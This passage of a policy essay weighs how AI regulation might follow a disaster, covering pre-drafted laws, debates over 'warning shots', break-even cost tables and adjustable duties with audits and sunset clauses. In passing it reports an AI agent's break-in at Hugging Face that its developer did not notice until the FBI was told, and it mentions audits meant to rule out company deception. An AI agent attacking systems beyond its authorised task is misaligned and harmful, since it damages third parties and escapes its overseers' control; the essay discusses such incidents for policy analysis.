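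An early ban could also be an overreaction, as Germany's reactor closures probably were. A temporary halt is easier to defend, because a government can lift it if the danger proves small, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Preparing for a smaller event

A third group expects major change to come only after a crisis and wants draft rules ready beforehand. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments settle the main duties and enforcement of an AI treaty in advance and leave the rest adaptable. Their model is an American draft on hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerant gases. It was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. They also recommend emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions,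 subject to court review.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm makes a similar case about Congress. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, and the rescue grew largely out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

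Train control after Chatsworth shows the same advantage. But gabsherm's examples are all laws that passed, so they cannot show how many drafts went unused. Chatham House includes a less encouraging case, the WannaCry ransomware, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

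A bigger problem is that ready-made drafts often don't address the cause of the disaster, which is Romano's complaint about financial law. The same problem has already come up with AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in Fortune (2026) that testing models before release doesn't cover their extensive use inside AI companies, where the break-in began.

Setting up institutions in advance carries less of this risk than preparing remedies in advance. An investigator with the power to demand a company's records is useful whatever goes wrong. After the Macondo blowout, the offshore regulator could act quickly because it already had the authority. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models. Giving one that authority would take a law, so preparing properly also requires Congress to act before the disaster.

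### Not counting on a warning

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power outage and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people recognize a warning only if they already understand what such an event would mean, so campaigners have to do the same persuading with or without a disaster.

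A comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who calls the idea of a "warning shot" circular. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so anyone who wants to can take it as evidence of safety. It counts as a warning shot only for the people it convinces. Birkland's theory of focusing events has the same weakness.

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects near misses to attract little political attention. He also worries that the first event that does attract attention will concern a side issue such as deepfakes. Legislators would then build the wrong defenses, as France did with the Maginot Line, and later warnings would have less effect because everyone would already have taken a position.

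Some near misses, however, have had large effects. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The original accident caused no detectable harm to the public, but it led to very costly rules. Repeated accidents also helped to produce both the chemical disclosure law and the train control mandate, so the idea that there is only one chance fits the record poorly.

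The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several that drew little response, including a largely automated attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which an attacker stole hundreds of millions of records. The Hugging Face break-in did less visible damage, yet fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data. One suggested reason for the stronger response is that the AI companies themselves told people the break-in was important. If so, Leicht was too pessimistic about near misses and Elmore is right that someone has to explain an event, though an explanation does not by itself produce a law.

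### A hypothetical break-even calculation

Suppose a mandate on AI developers would cost $40 billion a year and halve the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Both figures are invented. The loss is about what 1.1 million deaths would come to at $9 million each. The break-even probability is:

*p* = $40 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.8 percent a year

That is about once in 125 years. The table changes the inputs.

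| Yearly cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $10 trillion | 50% | 0.8% (once in 125 years) |
| $40 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 4% (once in 25 years) |
| $40 billion | $1 trillion | 50% | 8% (once in 12.5 years) |
| $40 billion | $100 trillion | 50% | 0.08% (once in 1,250 years) |
| $4 billion | $10 trillion | 50% | 0.08% (once in 1,250 years) |
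| $200 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 20% (once in 5 years) |

Forecasts exist for one kind of AI disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the median fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would therefore cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that would save an average of 850 lives a year, worth about $7.7 billion, far less than $40 billion.

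*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, also an increase of 0.85 percentage points. But its estimate of additional expected deaths is higher, at 12,000 a year, worth about $100 billion, because it assumes much deadlier epidemics. On that estimate, a $40 billion mandate would break even by removing 40 percent of the added risk, while on the other study's estimate it would not break even.

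Economists have also asked how much a society should spend to avert a disaster that would kill everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade, at most half of which spending could eliminate. He puts the present value of the rest of an average American's life at about 120 years of consumption. Removing the avoidable half of the risk is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6 of a year's income. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk.

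Some spending is worthwhile in this model if 0.5 (the effect of a year's GDP) × 10 (years) × 0.6 exceeds 1. The product is 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best level would be zero. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. For comparison, $40 billion is about 0.14 percent of American GDP.

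Jones's results make $40 billion look modest, but they depend on how effective safety spending is, which nobody has measured. He chose a wide range of values to reflect that uncertainty. A mandate's effectiveness could fall anywhere in the range, including where the right amount to spend is zero.

### What the calculation leaves out

The yearly chance of an AI disaster is much less certain than that of an oil blowout, which regulators could at least estimate from one real event. Expert forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

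The formula also fails for extinction, because almost any rule passes, however wasteful, so long as someone believes it would help. Eight billion lives at $9 million each come to $72 quadrillion. A $40 billion rule that halved the risk would break even at a yearly chance of extinction of about one in 900,000, and a $4 trillion rule at one in 9,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches similarly extreme results. In their model, society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year even when the risk is about 1 percent, and almost all of it to avoid certain extinction.

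The $9 million figure also comes from what people pay to avoid tiny risks to themselves, and there is little reason to think it can be scaled up to the whole species. The calculation omits what people lose by delaying AI. Jones notes that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI extended people's lives. Those delayed benefits should count against the mandate, just as deaths from the drug lag should count against the 1962 amendments.

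A mandate removes a smaller share of the risk when some rivals do not have to comply. If the rule covers only half the developers that create the risk, *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the break-even probability doubles to 1.6 percent. If the rule also helps less careful competitors catch up, the benefit could disappear. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which senior officials faced an imaginary crisis over a government-backed model. When a downloadable competitor with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, the officials lost their leverage over the first model.

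A warning shot might not persuade AI developers to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models each developer as choosing between deploying first and letting a rival do so. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm counts the same against either option and cancels out. Learning that the damage would be worse than expected therefore gives a developer no new reason to wait, and gives it a reason to hurry if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Liability that fell only on the developer responsible would change this result, and so could rules that bind both competitors, like those of the Montreal Protocol.

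### How an AI disaster might differ

The historical disasters were mostly easy to see and trace. Elixir Sulfanilamide came from one company, and investigators at Macondo could examine the blowout preventer. An AI disaster might look like an ordinary software failure, cyberattack or disease outbreak for weeks or months. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been told. A developer with something to hide might have taken much longer to disclose the incident.

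Leicht thinks this delay could waste the policy window, because attention peaks when the harm happens, not when someone finds its cause. COVID-19 supports his view, since governments still disagree about its origin. People who agree on the cause of an incident can still disagree about what it means. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned the break-in to its advantage, because a warning about a model's power also advertises the model.

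The attack on Hugging Face took hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources. Rules move far more slowly, and the SAFE bill allows 18 months before most of its measures start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in those 18 months.

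Some backfits could be quicker and cheaper for AI than for reactors or railroads, because a developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers within hours, without tearing out pipes or waiting for radio frequencies. The developer loses this advantage once the model's files are public.

### Rules that can tighten and loosen

Regulators could avoid both overreaction and decline by starting with light duties and specifying in advance what would make them heavier. The largest banks already work under such a system. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began scoring them, and a high enough score automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

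The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations does not adjust automatically, so it will cover more and more ordinary models as computing grows, and it can also miss dangerous ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold attaches duties to the computing used to run a model after training.

Thresholds based on what a model can do would follow the danger more closely. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that they depend on company reports that regulators cannot easily check, whereas computing power is easier to verify. Romano gives a discouraging precedent from banking, where international rules that let banks use their own risk ratings to set capital requirements failed badly in the financial crisis.

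Outside auditors could reduce that problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit's conclusions would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

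The sunset clauses that Romano proposes for crisis laws are another safeguard. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) contrasts Sarbanes-Oxley with the Patriot Act, passed after September 11. Some of the Patriot Act's most controversial powers had an expiry date, which forced Congress to debate them again in a calmer atmosphere. According to Romano in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), such clauses are rare because they make the law less predictable for firms and because legislators dislike leaving decisions to a future Congress.

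Expiry dates protect against overreaction but make a rule easier to end, because opponents only have to block its renewal. It therefore makes sense to treat cheap and expensive duties differently, as in this hypothetical design.

| What triggers the duty | Duty | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing any frontier model | Report incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Permanent |
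| A model can break into well-defended systems unaided | Independent testing before internal use | Reviewed every three years, but continues unless the regulator shows it is no longer needed |
| A model fails that test or causes a serious incident | The regulator can stop its use | 90 days, renewable only with published reasons and a right of appeal |

The permanent duty would cost little and supply the evidence for the others. The time limit on the last duty would protect a developer from an open-ended halt like the one that kept Japan's reactors idle. It should also be possible to tighten duties again. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests matching safety measures to the phase of each type of incident, and notes that a controlled problem can get out of control again if a safeguard fails.

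These measures would fail if the regulator lacked money or staff, so the testing would need steady funding, perhaps from fees set by law. Waivers would also need monitoring. Romano favors them because they let regulators experiment on a small scale, but granting many of them, as BSEE reportedly did for its well control rule, can make a rule ineffective. Publishing each waiver would make it harder to weaken a rule this way unnoticed. At every review, the regulator could also publish a new break-even probability, along with its estimates of the rule's cost and the share of risk it removes, so that anyone who wanted to loosen or tighten the rule would have to say which number had changed.
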